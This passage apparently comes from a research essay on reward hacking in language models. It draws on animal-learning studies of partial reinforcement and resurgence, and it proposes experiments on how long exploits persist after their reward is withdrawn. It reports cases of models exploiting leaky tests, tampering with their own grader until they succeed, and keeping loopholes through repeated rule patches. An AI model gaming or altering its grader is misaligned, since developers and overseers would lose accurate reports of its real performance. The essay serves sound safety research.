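This still does not test persistence, mainly because the researchers never permanently stopped the rewards to see how long the trigger lasted. In addition, the exploit was rewarded on every attempt in some steps and on none in others, whereas a rat's partial schedule mixes rewarded and unrewarded trials. *Checking the Checkers* also mentions a trigger that "fires only half the time", which the model did not exploit. It attributes this to the trigger's weak connection with correct answers, so the result may have little to do with the probability of reward.

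Naturally occurring grading errors are often irregular in a different sense. They turn up on scattered tasks with no common trick, so a model can't easily build a habit of exploiting them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a widely used set of programming tests that accept some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps.

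### After a loophole closes

The best evidence on what happens when an exploit is no longer rewarded comes from Beigi and colleagues, whose model almost stopped using its exploit after they switched to the complete tests. The exploit had been rewarded reliably until then, so the experiment does not test the effect of irregular reward. It does show that an exploit can fade quickly when the model can do honest work instead. The exploit returned quickly under the flawed tests, which suggests that it had been suppressed more than erased.

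A model can also drop an exploit without any change in reward, if the exploit depends on a cue. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models with a sentence about the loophole in every prompt, and both came to exploit it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed that sentence after training, exploitation almost disappeared. Measuring persistence under a new prompt would therefore have wrongly suggested that training had hardly affected the models.

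An agent that gives up an exploit after it fails may try it again later. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that tried to alter their own grader, failed, and returned to honest work. They later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce.

In practice, many repairs leave part of the reward in place. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in simulated rules, and the researchers added a new restriction each time a model found one. Over 100 rounds in five settings, most scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. In simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the models adapted to the wording of each restriction but kept the same underlying exploit. Loopholes found by reinforcement learning also survived longer than those found by a method that only rewrites the prompt. These cases don't show persistence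 in the psychologists' sense, because the exploits were still earning reward.

A partial repair resembles one animal experiment, in which Chan gave rats food at a much lower rate than before instead of stopping it entirely. Rats trained on the partial schedule still persisted longer than the others. A developer who makes an exploit work less often without closing it completely may create similar conditions, though the rat result would apply only to an agent that can remember its recent attempts.

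Removing one source of reward can bring back an older behaviour. In Epstein and Skinner's (1980) *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, pigeons pecked at a moving dot because it came before food. When the dot no longer predicted food, pecking dropped nearly to zero. When the researchers then stopped the food altogether, the birds resumed at nearly 200 pecks a minute before slowing down. If a model abandons one exploit for another, its developer might check for the first after closing the second.

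### An experiment on occasional exploits

*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of grading errors, but it describes none that varies how often an exploit is rewarded and then measures how long the exploit lasts after the rewards stop. No such study has been found elsewhere.

Researchers could cheaply test how occasional reward affects unwanted behaviour by training a model with a hidden bonus for using a chosen word. Prime Intellect reports that one of its runs with a hidden bonus cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes. Researchers could give the bonus every time the word appeared, a random half of the time, or a random fifth of the time. In a second set of runs, they could double the bonus when it was given half the time and multiply it by five when it was given a fifth of the time, which would keep the average bonus constant. Once 90 per cent of the texts in a run contained the word, they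 would withdraw the bonus and count the training updates until fewer than 10 per cent did.

The exploit has to lower the model's reward once the bonus ends. A word like "silver" does almost no harm to a text, so nothing in training would then discourage it, and it could persist as spurious behaviour under any schedule. Making every text that contains the word fail a check in the visible task would solve this. It also matters that the bonus ends when 90 per cent of texts contain the word. At that rate, about four in five groups of 16 texts include at least one without the word, which training can favour. At 99 per cent, only about one in seven would.

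Under the basic policy rule, the word should fade equally fast in every run, although it should take longer to become established with an occasional bonus. If the word lasted longer after an occasional bonus, the longer training might be the cause. A run with a small, constant bonus, set so that the word took just as long to spread, would help rule that out.

A separate test should study behaviour within a single session, where an agent has the memory that the training rule lacks. Researchers could give each agent 40 similar tasks in a row and a trick that fools the checker. During the first 20 tasks, the trick would work every time for some agents and on a random half of the tasks for others. It would then stop working for both groups, without any announcement. If agents behave like Chan and Harris's rats, those in the second group should try the trick about twice as many times before giving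 up. Hochman and Erev's results suggest repeating the test with easier and harder tasks, since an agent with a good honest alternative may seldom use an unreliable trick.
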